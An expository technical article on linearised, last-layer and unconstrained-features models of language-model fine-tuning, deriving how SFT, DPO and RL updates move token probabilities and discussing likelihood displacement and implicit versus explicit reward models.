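# Linearised and last-layer models of how language models change under fine-tuning

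## What fine-tuning changes, and what a simplified model leaves out

Developers build a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. In fine-tuning, they continue training it on a much smaller set of example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, or problems whose solutions a program can check. Fine-tuning turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests, and later fine-tuning can weaken these behaviours. Full fine-tuning changes all the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains only a small addition to those weights.

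Nobody can yet work out from the data and the starting weights what fine-tuning will do to a model, so the usual way to find out is to run it. Theorists who want an answer in advance often replace the network with a simpler model whose training they can analyse by hand. Three such models recur in the literature, and each fixes or ignores some part of the real network that fine-tuning changes.

### The softmax model

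A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$. Its input at any moment is a context $x$: the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. A transformer, the standard network architecture, turns the context into a vector $h_x$ of $d$ numbers, the hidden embedding. The output layer $W$ is a matrix with one row per token. Multiplying it by $h_x$ gives every token a score, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum:

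$$\pi_\theta(v \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_x)_v = \frac{\exp\langle W_v, h_x\rangle}{\sum_{v'}\exp\langle W_{v'}, h_x\rangle}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, those in $W$ and those in the transformer below it. A response $y$ is a sequence of tokens, and its probability is a product with one factor per token:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{softmax}(W h_{x,y_{<k}})_{y_k}$$

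where $y_{<k}$ means the tokens before the $k$-th. The notation is that of Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, a study of what preference training does to response probabilities. A 500-token answer involves 500 contexts and so 500 hidden embeddings, all multiplied by the same $W$. The last step of the computation is very simple, and nearly everything complicated about a transformer sits inside $h$. Two of the three replacements exploit this by putting something easier in the place of $h$.

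### What the training objectives reward

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example responses and raises their probability. The loss for one example is the negative log-probability of the response, summed over its tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a model that has already gone through SFT. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual pipeline. The model writes pairs of answers, human labellers pick the better one, and developers fit a reward model $r(x,y)$ to the choices. The fit relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The language model then maximises

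$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the same form of objective but replaces the learned reward with an automatic check. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for instance, a response gets a reward of 1 if a verifier judges it equivalent to the known answer and 0 otherwise.

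Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same optimum without a separate reward model. The distribution that maximises $J$ has a closed form, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on a preferred response $y^+$ and a dispreferred response $y^-$:

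$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta_\theta(y^+)-\Delta_\theta(y^-)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\Delta_\theta(y)$ is the log-ratio of a response, meaning its log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under the reference model.

This loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can decrease while both responses become less probable, provided the log-probability of the dispreferred response falls faster.

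Much current reinforcement learning on language models uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and every token in a response gets the same weight, which is the response's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update raises the probability of tokens with positive weight and lowers the probability of those with negative weight. A clip limits how far one batch can push the probabilities, and the loss includes a KL penalty.

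The textbook objective includes a KL penalty, but *AgentMath* (2025) runs GRPO without it to encourage exploration. Any theory that relies on the penalty to keep the model near its starting point does not cover such a run unless there is some other reason to expect small changes.

### How one update reaches other prompts

Training proceeds by gradient descent: compute how the loss changes with each weight, and move all weights a small step $\eta$ downhill. Letting $\eta$ shrink to zero turns the sequence of steps into a smooth curve, the gradient flow:

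$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

The loss never rises along this curve. Razin and colleagues justify the idealisation by the small learning rates typical of fine-tuning, and the *DeepSeekMath* run, on a model with 7 billion parameters, used a rate of one millionth. But most practitioners train with Adam or a related optimiser, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so their training departs from this curve even when the steps are small.

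The loss depends on the weights only through the logits. Write $z(x) = W h_x$ for the logits at context $x$, and $g_u$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits at a training context $x_u$. Applying the chain rule twice, once to find how the weights move and once to find how the logits at some other context $x_o$ respond, gives

$$\frac{dz(x_o)}{dt} = -\sum_u K(x_o, x_u)\, g_u, \qquad K(x_o,x_u) = \frac{\partial z(x_o)}{\partial\theta}\left(\frac{\partial z(x_u)}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}$$

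The factor $g_u$ describes how the loss pushes the logits of the training example. The empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK), $K$, describes how that push affects the logits of another input through the shared weights. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) uses the same split for single gradient steps, where it holds up to an error of order $\eta^2$, and adds a third factor that converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability.

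Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with Sydney at probability 0.7, Canberra at 0.2 and Melbourne at 0.1, and a developer trains it on "Canberra". For SFT the pull is the target minus the current prediction, so the loss pushes the three logits by −0.7, +0.8 and −0.1. If the kernel between this prompt and a paraphrase is 0.5, the paraphrase's logits move half as much in the same directions, and if it is zero, they don't move. In general the kernel $K$ is a matrix, so the pull on one token can also move the logits of others. Ren and Sutherland show how training on one input changes predictions for another in a small classifier of handwritten digits. Training on a 4 also raises the probability of the label "4" for images of a 9, because the network treats the two shapes as similar.

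For a response token $y$, the pull has the form $c(\pi - e_y)$ under every objective above, where $c$ is a number and $e_y$ is the vector with a 1 at token $y$ and zeros elsewhere. SFT has $c = 1$. DPO has $c = \beta(1-a)$ on the tokens of the preferred response and $c = -\beta(1-a)$ on those of the dispreferred one, where $a$ is the value of $\sigma$ inside the loss. When training starts from the reference model, $a$ is one half. It approaches one as training separates the pair, so the pull weakens on pairs the model already ranks correctly. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) derives the corresponding formula for reinforcement learning, where $c$ is the reward minus the KL penalty and the pull is averaged over responses the model has just generated.

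The objectives differ in the sign and size of $c$ and in where the responses come from. The same kernel appears in all of them, so a simplifying assumption about it carries over from SFT to DPO to reinforcement learning. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) similarly treats many of the more complex fine-tuning methods as variations on SFT in terms of their gradients.

### Why the equation does not close

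The equation for $dz/dt$ would settle the matter if $K$ were known throughout training. But $K$ depends on the weights, and the weights are moving. One can write down an equation for how $K$ changes, and Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, did this for fully connected networks trained on a squared loss. The rate of change of the kernel, which compares two inputs, depends on a kernel that compares three. The rate of change of that one depends on a kernel over four inputs, and so on without end:

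$$\partial_t K^{(r)}(x_1,\dots,x_r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n} K^{(r+1)}(x_1,\dots,x_r,x_u)\,\big(f(x_u)-y_u\big)$$

with $f(x_u) - y_u$ the current error on training example $u$ out of $n$. No finite number of these equations determines the solution. Huang and Yau prove that one can cut the chain off with little error when the layers are wide enough, since the ordinary kernel then changes at a rate of order one over the width. Their proof covers randomly initialised networks with smooth activations. It does not cover a pretrained transformer with a softmax on top.

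*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient in a training run, but identifies an obstacle in dynamics that are "nonlinear, coupled, and high-dimensional". Anyone with the hardware can compute the path by training the network, but theorists lack a shorter way to calculate the result.

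### Three replacements

Each replacement makes the problem tractable by restricting what can move or what can influence what.

| Replacement | What training changes | What contexts share | What can never happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer model (fixed $h$) | $W$ only | $W$, with an influence set by the fixed inner products of hidden embeddings | A hidden embedding moves, so contexts that start out alike stay alike |
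| Unconstrained-features model (free $h$) | $W$, and a separate $h$ for every context | $W$ only | An update on one context directly moves the hidden embedding of another |
| Linearised model | All weights, with the logits a first-order (straight-line) function of them | All weights, through gradients computed once at the starting point | The influence of one input on another changes during training |

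The last-layer model is a special case of the linearised model. Logits are linear in $W$, so the first-order expansion is exact if everything below $W$ is frozen. Razin and colleagues instead use the unconstrained-features model from Mixon and colleagues (2022), which trains both $W$ and the hidden embeddings $h$. Because it multiplies the two, the model is not linear in what it trains. It leaves out the network that connects the embeddings of different prompts. In a transformer, the same weights produce all the embeddings, so an update that moves the embedding of one prompt will usually move those of its paraphrases too. When the embeddings are free, the update affects a paraphrase only through $W$.

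The linearised model keeps those ties but holds their strength constant. With a squared loss, its training has an explicit solution, given by the standard method of kernel regression. With the softmax losses above, the equation for the logits contains no other changing quantities, because $K$ is fixed. But the equation is still nonlinear and generally has no explicit solution, so researchers solve it numerically or analyse it one step at a time.

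### Three meanings of "the simple model predicts fine-tuning"

A claim that a simplified model predicts fine-tuning can mean that it matches the fine-tuned model's final accuracy, its path through training, or its behaviour on new prompts. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Final accuracy is the easiest thing to measure and the least informative about mechanism. Two models that each answer 90% of a test set correctly may disagree on as much as 20% of it, if their mistakes fall on different questions. A difference in accuracy is still informative. Huang and Yau cite a finding that convolutional networks, which are often used for images, beat their own fixed-kernel versions by 5 to 6%, and Simon and colleagues note that linearised models often overestimate how much data a network needs, because they cannot learn new features. Much of that evidence comes from networks that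 start from random weights. A pretrained language model begins with good features, so freezing them could well do less harm.

Matching the path is a stricter requirement, because the outputs of the real network and the simplified one must stay close throughout training. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier studies for assuming this closeness in fine-tuning without measuring it. It proposes a penalty that keeps the model near its pretrained state, which makes the linear description more accurate but also changes the training run being described.

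A weaker version of the path claim may be more realistic. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's eNTK changes during fine-tuning, but its directional structure stays very stable. If the kernel at time $t$ were exactly the starting kernel times some positive number $s(t)$, the model would follow the path that the starting kernel predicts, only faster or slower. A theory could then correctly predict the order in which a model learns things but not when it learns them. Ren and Sutherland make a similar assumption, that the relative influence of one example on the others stays roughly stable. A constant kernel is sufficient for this but not necessary.

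A developer who asks, for example, whether a fine-tune on harmless data will make a model refuse fewer dangerous requests mostly cares about behaviour on new prompts. That behaviour depends on $K$ between the training data and prompts outside it, where an error may barely affect average accuracy on the fine-tuning task. The unconstrained-features model is weakest here because the embedding of an unseen prompt never moves in it. It can still be useful for studying the training examples themselves. Razin and colleagues used it to predict which preference pairs would lower the probability of their own preferred responses, then trained models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters on selected pairs and tracked those same pairs. The predicted ranking held up well, which supports the model as an account of the training examples but leaves its predictions for other prompts largely untested.

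## Fixed features with a trained output layer

Because the last-layer model trains only $W$ and keeps every hidden embedding fixed, its kernel is very simple:

$$K(x_o,x_u) = \langle h_{x_o}, h_{x_u}\rangle\, I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. An update on one context pushes the logits of another by the same amounts times a single number, which a researcher can compute for any two prompts before training starts. In a real transformer this is only the output-layer part of the kernel.

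### The last-layer model and the log-linear policy

Much of the theory of RLHF uses another model with fixed features, the log-linear policy. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, define it in essentially this form:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\theta\cdot\phi(x,y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\theta\cdot\phi(x,y'))}$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a fixed vector that describes a prompt $x$ and a whole response $y$, $\theta$ is the vector that training adjusts, and the sum is over all possible responses to $x$.

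If all responses are one token long, the last-layer model is a log-linear policy. Take $\theta$ to be the entries of $W$, and let $\phi(x,y)$ be a matrix with $h_x$ in the row for token $y$ and zeros elsewhere. For longer responses the two models separate. In the last-layer model the log-probability of a response is

$$\log\pi_W(y \mid x) = \sum_{k}\langle W_{y_k}, h_{x,y_{<k}}\rangle - \sum_{k}\log Z_W(x,y_{<k}), \qquad Z_W(c) = \sum_{v}\exp\langle W_v, h_c\rangle$$

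The first sum is linear in $W$, just as $\theta\cdot\phi$ is linear in $\theta$. But the log-linear policy subtracts a single normaliser that depends only on the prompt, while the last-layer model subtracts one for every token, and each depends on the preceding tokens. The log-linear normaliser is a sum over all possible responses, which would have more than $10^{2000}$ terms for 500-token responses and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Language models avoid this sum by normalising one token at a time, so results about log-linear policies do not automatically apply to them, even when the transformer is frozen.

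### Where DPO is convex

Terms that depend only on the prompt cancel in the DPO loss. For a log-linear policy this removes the normaliser, and the loss on one pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\theta\cdot\big[\phi(x,y^+)-\phi(x,y^-)\big] - b\Big), \qquad b = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

with $b$ a constant. This is logistic regression, the standard method for separating two classes with a linear rule, with the difference between the two feature vectors as its input. The function $-\log\sigma$ is convex, and a convex function of a linear expression is convex too. Every local minimum of a convex loss is a global one, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor solution.

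The same argument applies to one-token responses in the last-layer model. Both logits are computed from the same $h_x$ and share a normaliser, which cancels, so the sigmoid's input is $\beta\langle W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}, h_x\rangle$ minus its starting value. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024) and *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) build on this reduction.

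With longer responses, most normalisers stay. If the two responses differ from their first token on, only the normaliser of the bare prompt cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi_W(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_W(y^-\mid x)} = \text{(linear in } W) - \sum_{k\ge 2}\log Z_W(x,y^+_{<k}) + \sum_{k\ge 2}\log Z_W(x,y^-_{<k})$$

Each $\log Z_W$ is convex in $W$, so the terms with a minus sign in this log-ratio are concave. The DPO loss is a decreasing convex function of the log-ratio, so it would be convex in $W$ if these were the only $\log Z_W$ terms. The dispreferred response adds terms with a plus sign, and with them the log-ratio need not be concave, so the argument fails. SFT has no such terms, so its loss is convex in the last-layer model for responses of any length.

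A small example shows how convexity fails. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, $\beta = 1$, the preferred response is one token long, and the dispreferred response begins differently and has a second token with a starting probability of one half. If the embeddings of the two contexts point in different directions, $W$ can change so that the first-token logits stay fixed and only the second token's logit advantage over the alternative, $s$, varies. The loss is then $\log(1+2\sigma(s))$, which is about 0.01 at $s=-5$, 0.69 at $s=0$ and 1.09 at $s=5$. A convex function with the same values at $s=\pm5$ could be at most 0.55 at $s=0$. Gradient descent may still find a good solution, but convexity no longer guarantees it.

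### Convergence guarantees and their price

Nika and colleagues use the log-linear policy to compare RLHF with DPO, and they prove the kind of guarantee that nobody has for a full transformer. They measure the suboptimality gap, meaning the expected reward that the trained policy loses against the best possible one. After $t$ steps of gradient descent on $n$ preference pairs, the gap for DPO is of order

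$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{opt}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;+\; \frac{d_P}{\beta n} \;+\; \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(1-\frac{\beta}{n}\Big)^{t}$$

where $d_P$ is the number of policy parameters. The first term is the cost of staying near the reference model, the second comes from having limited data, and the third from stopping early. RLHF has the same first term, a data term of order $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ up to logarithmic factors, with $d_R$ the number of reward parameters, and optimisation terms that also shrink exponentially. If a developer sets $\beta$ in proportion to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, the data term for DPO becomes $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, and the comparison comes down to whether the reward model or the policy has fewer parameters.

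Nika and colleagues assume that there are finitely many prompts and responses, that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, that the true reward is linear in known fixed features, and that the best policy under the KL penalty is log-linear. When the true reward is not linear, they find that RLHF keeps a constant extra error, while DPO has an extra error term that shrinks with a suitable choice of $\beta$.

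The exponential rate for DPO depends on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared length of the gradient to stay above a fixed multiple of the excess loss. Fixed features make this possible because the log-odds are linear in $\theta$. The policy class also limits the length of $\theta$. Some such limit is necessary because, when the features separate every pair perfectly, the logistic loss has no minimum and the weights can grow without bound. The gradient then shrinks about as fast as the loss, so its square shrinks much faster and the condition fails.

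Even where the assumptions hold, the result is more useful for describing how the gap scales than for predicting the outcome of a particular run. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, has an output layer with 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, or about 131 million parameters. With 10,000 preference pairs and constants ignored, $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ is about 114, but rewards in this theory lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than 1. The same calculation for a reward model with 4,096 parameters gives about 0.64. At $\beta = 0.1$, halving the optimisation term takes about 69,000 passes over the whole dataset.

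### One pair of one-token answers

The simplest case has an exact formula. Train the last-layer model with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers, and write $p_+$ and $p_-$ for the current probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred tokens. Since the normalisers cancel, gradient flow changes only two rows of $W$:

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = \beta(1-a)\,(e_{y^+}-e_{y^-})\,h_x^{\top}$$

where $a$ is again the value of the sigmoid inside the loss. The gradient of $\log\pi(y^+\mid x)$ with respect to $W$ is $(e_{y^+}-\pi)\,h_x^{\top}$, and the inner product of the two gives

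$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y^+\mid x) = \beta(1-a)\,\big(1-p_+ + p_-\big)\,\|h_x\|^2$$

Every factor is positive, so the preferred token always gains probability. For the dispreferred token, the bracket becomes $-(1+p_+-p_-)$, so that token always loses probability. For every other token, the bracket becomes $p_- - p_+$.

In the earlier example, Sydney has probability 0.7, Canberra 0.2 and Melbourne 0.1. If DPO trains the model to prefer Canberra to Sydney, the brackets are 1.5 for Canberra, −0.5 for Sydney and 0.5 for Melbourne. Melbourne gains probability at first, although no training example mentions it, because Sydney is losing so much. Melbourne's probability starts to fall once Canberra overtakes Sydney.

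The result holds for steps of any size, because each step raises one logit, lowers another by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged, which can only increase the first token's probability. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin et al.) uses this result to argue against some explanations of likelihood displacement, a fall in the probability of preferred responses during preference training. The explanations it disputes assume fixed embeddings. The paper reports displacement in real models trained on a single pair of one-token answers, so something that the last-layer model leaves out must have caused it.

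"Always rises" covers only one pair and one token, however. With several prompts, Razin and colleagues show that another pair $(\tilde x,\tilde y^+,\tilde y^-)$ adds a term proportional to

$$\Big(\mathbb{1}[y^+=\tilde y^+]-\mathbb{1}[y^+=\tilde y^-]+\pi(\tilde y^-\mid x)-\pi(\tilde y^+\mid x)\Big)\,\langle h_x,h_{\tilde x}\rangle$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. They derive this with free embeddings, but the term comes from the shared $W$ and so survives when the embeddings are fixed. It is negative if, for example, a similar prompt has the preferred token as its dispreferred answer. It can also be negative when the two pairs have no token in common, provided the other pair's preferred token is already the likelier of its two at $x$.

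With longer responses, training on even one preference pair can lower the probability of the preferred answer. If the preferred answer is "yes" and the dispreferred answer repeats "yes" several times in contexts with similar embeddings, the gradient terms that lower the probability of "yes" can outweigh the single term that raises it.

### Separable preferences and the speed of learning

Averaging the one-token update over a dataset gives a prediction about training speed. Im and Li study it with Anthropic's Persona dataset, where each persona, such as agreeableness, comes with 500 statements that fit it and 500 that do not. The prompt asks the model whether it would say the statement. DPO trains it to answer "Yes" if the statement fits the persona and "No" if it does not, so only the difference between the "Yes" and "No" rows of $W$ matters.

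At the start of training $a$ is one half for every example, and the first step changes $W$ by

$$\frac{\eta\beta}{4}\,(e_{\text{Yes}}-e_{\text{No}})\,b^{\top}$$

where $b$ is the mean hidden embedding of the "Yes" statements minus that of the "No" statements. Under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient, so a persona whose two groups lie twice as far apart starts with a loss that falls four times as fast. Im and Li call this distance the distinguishability of the preference.

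Their first theorem extends the result beyond the first step. If $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the true means of the two groups, then with high probability

$$\|W(t)-W(0)\| \le 6\,\eta\beta t\,\|\mu_+-\mu_-\|$$

This upper bound shows that poorly separated preferences move $W$ slowly, but it doesn't prove that well-separated ones move it fast. A second theorem gives a lower bound under a tighter limit on the spread within each group. For a limited number of steps, the direction that divides "Yes" from "No" turns towards $\mu_+-\mu_-$ at least linearly in time. A third theorem extends this result to a guarantee on training accuracy, if enough examples lie far enough from the dividing line.

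All three theorems assume a fixed transformer, one-token answers, equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" statements, a small enough learning rate, and embeddings that are independent draws from distributions without very heavy tails. They also assume that the embedding coordinates become independent after standardisation, which is a strong assumption for a transformer. Im and Li report that the conditions on means and covariances hold for Llama-2-7B with small constants.

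When they trained only the output layer of that model on five personas, the norm of the weight change grew linearly, and faster for the more separable personas. They then trained all the weights for one epoch with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Loss still fell faster for the more separable personas, on both training and test statements, and Mistral-7B showed a similar pattern. This supports the predicted ordering but is weaker evidence for the mechanism, because statements that a model already represents very differently are probably easier to learn with almost any training method, whether or not most of the learning happens in $W$.

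When a model is trained on several personas at once, the first update is proportional to the average $\bar b$ of the individual differences $b_i$, and the average logit gain on persona $i$ is proportional to $\bar b\cdot b_i$. If two personas have perpendicular differences of length 3 and 1, the first gains nine times as much as the second. In full fine-tuning, the loss curves of two personas separated when the predicted gap was large and stayed close together when it was small. A model can therefore be slow to learn a preference that is very important to the developer, just because the pretrained embeddings hardly distinguish the preference's two sides.

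Full fine-tuning also moved the two groups of embeddings further apart and made them more concentrated, which the last-layer model rules out. Im and Li reasoned that a model in this state should learn reversed preferences faster than the base model, and it did when they flipped the labels. Their prediction applies fixed-feature theory to the features as they stand after fine-tuning. This is a sensible way to use the theory, but the change in the features has to be measured because the theory cannot predict it.

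### Tokens that never appear in training

Razin and colleagues use the last-layer model to explain a difference in accuracy between two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model scores a response by $\langle u,h_{x,y}\rangle$, where $u$ is a trained vector and $h_{x,y}$ is the hidden embedding of the complete response. An implicit reward model scores it by $\beta\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$, the quantity that DPO trains. Both can start from the same language model and use the same data and loss, yet earlier studies found that implicit reward models often rank new answers less accurately than explicit ones.

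Their theorem on this gap assumes fixed hidden embeddings, one-token training responses, a small learning rate, and training data that both reward models can fit perfectly. On test pairs in which neither token occurred as a response in training, the implicit model has an accuracy of exactly 0.5 at every step, however good the embeddings are. Because the normaliser cancels, a row of $W$ receives a gradient only if its token appears in a training pair, so the rows for unseen tokens never change. The implicit rewards of these tokens remain tied, and a tie counts as half a correct answer. In SFT the normaliser remains, so every row receives a gradient. The explicit model, by contrast, given enough training, correctly ranks every test pair that the maximum-margin separator of the training embeddings ranks correctly.

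The theorem does not rule out learning across prompts. Razin and colleagues note that Im and Li later proved, under similar conditions, that implicit reward models can generalise well to new prompts when the possible answers stay the same.

For longer responses, still with fixed embeddings, an update that raises token $v$ in one context changes the log-probability of token $w$ in another in proportion to $\rho\,\langle h,h'\rangle$, where $h$ and $h'$ are the two embeddings and

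$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[w=v]-\pi(w\mid c)-\pi(v\mid c')+\sum_{z}\pi(z\mid c)\,\pi(z\mid c')$$

with $c$ the training context and $c'$ the other one. Suppose both contexts give "Yes" 0.5, "Sure" 0.4 and "No" 0.1. Raising "Yes" in the first has a coefficient of 0.42 for "Yes" in the second and −0.48 for "Sure". The two words mean nearly the same thing here, but as tokens they compete for probability. An explicit reward model has no such coefficient, and its update depends on the response embeddings alone.

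Razin and colleagues tested these ideas with all weights trained. In a controlled experiment, they wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and then tested paraphrases. The explicit models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. The implicit models ranked the original wordings perfectly but were right on only about 2% of the paraphrased pairs. This is much worse than the 50% in the theorem, so frozen rows cannot fully explain the result. A negative $\rho$ might explain the reversal, because it lets training on one wording lower the score of another wording of the same answer.

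They also trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on two larger preference datasets, UltraFeedback for general chat and RewardMATH for mathematics. The mean accuracies were:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out chat | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback | The same chat, paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
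| RewardMATH | Held-out mathematics | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

The implicit models do worse than the explicit models in both tests that change the wording but not the subject, as the theory predicts, although the gap ranges from 6 to 47 points. Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models struggle because they must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. They used Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. An implicit model recognised these with 99.3% accuracy on new graphs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, even though it never generated a correct one.

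Training the features adds further terms to the update. Razin and colleagues argue that these terms don't cancel the token-level effect, since the fixed-embedding analysis matches experiment. In the third row of the table, implicit models lead by ten points on mathematics and code after training on chat. The analysis gives explicit models no particular advantage on a new subject, but it doesn't explain this lead, and the paper leaves that question to future work.

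## Hidden embeddings as free parameters: why preferred answers can lose probability

In the last-layer model, DPO on a single pair of one-token answers always raises the probability of the preferred answer. In real language models, DPO sometimes lowers it. The simplest change to the model that allows this is to let the hidden embedding change along with $W$. The unconstrained-features model does this crudely, by dropping the transformer and treating every hidden embedding as a set of trainable numbers.

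### A model from the study of classifiers

*Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (Mixon, Parshall and Pi, 2020) proposed the model to study neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training, when a classifier already gets every training example right. The hidden embeddings of each class shrink towards a single point. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) describes how the points for the different classes converge to an arrangement in which they are all the same distance from the origin and every pair is separated by the same angle. With three classes, the points form an equilateral triangle centred on the origin.

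Only a very flexible network can arrange its embeddings so neatly. Mixon and colleagues took this flexibility to the extreme and let the embedding of each training example go anywhere, so that the trainable parameters are

$$\theta = \{W\}\cup\{h_x : x \text{ a training context}\}$$

They concede that such a model has "no hope of generalizing to a test set", because it defines embeddings only for the training examples. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review, traces the model to the assumption that the network is expressive enough to classify its training set perfectly. Even then, a real network may be unable to reach the collapsed arrangement. *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (2024) studies when a two-layer network can reach it if its hidden embeddings cannot have negative entries. This depends on whether, for the given data, some first-layer weights send each class to its own point, with all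 the points at right angles.

Razin and colleagues put the model to a different use in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They ask which way the probabilities are moving at a given moment, and not where the embeddings end up after long training. For that purpose the assumption that matters is the one about the kernel:

$$K(x_o,x_u) = \langle h_{x_o},h_{x_u}\rangle\, I \;+\; \mathbb{1}[x_o=x_u]\; W W^{\top}$$

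The first summand comes from training $W$ and is the whole kernel of the last-layer model. The second comes from training the embeddings. In a transformer, it would be $W J_{x_o}J_{x_u}^{\top}W^{\top}$, where $J_x$ holds the derivatives of $h_x$ with respect to all the weights below the output layer. The unconstrained-features model replaces $J_{x_o}J_{x_u}^{\top}$ with the identity matrix if the two contexts are the same and with zero if they differ. It therefore assumes that embeddings move at a particular speed and that training on one context never moves the embedding of another.

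### The condition for a fall

Likelihood displacement occurs when training lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the training data, even though it also lowers the loss. Razin and colleagues call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for instance because they mean the opposite.

One condition covers every model trained by gradient flow on a single preference pair. Write $g_+$ and $g_-$ for the gradients of $\log\pi(y^+\mid x)$ and $\log\pi(y^-\mid x)$ with respect to whatever the model trains. Then

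$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y^+\mid x) = \beta(1-a)\Big(\|g_+\|^2-\langle g_+,g_-\rangle\Big)$$

The preferred response loses probability exactly when $\langle g_+,g_-\rangle$ exceeds $\|g_+\|^2$, which means that the component of $g_-$ along $g_+$ is longer than $g_+$ itself. Similar gradients are not enough to cause this. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) quotes a pair from the UltraFeedback dataset in which both answers are "Female.", so the two gradients are equal and training on the pair changes nothing.

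The simplified models differ in the gradients they put into this formula. For one-token answers, the unconstrained-features model gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y^+\mid x)=\beta(1-a)\Big[\underbrace{(1-p_++p_-)\,\|h_x\|^2}_{\text{from training } W}+\underbrace{\langle W_{y^+}-\bar W,\;W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\rangle}_{\text{from training } h_x}\Big]$$

where $\bar W=\sum_v \pi(v\mid x)\,W_v$ is the average row of the output layer, weighted by the current probabilities. The part from $W$ is the last-layer formula and is never negative. The part from $h_x$ can have either sign. DPO moves the embedding along $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$, which is the direction that widens the gap between the two logits fastest. But this movement also changes the logit of every other token, and if the others gain enough, the preferred token loses probability.

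Multiplying out the second part gives the first theorem of Razin and colleagues. Two of the resulting terms can be negative:

$$-(1-p_++p_-)\,\langle W_{y^+},W_{y^-}\rangle \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\sum_{v\ne y^+,y^-}\pi(v\mid x)\,\langle W_v,\,W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\rangle$$

The preferred token's probability falls faster if its row of the unembedding matrix resembles the dispreferred token's row, or if other likely tokens have rows that point in the direction of the preferred token's row minus the dispreferred token's.

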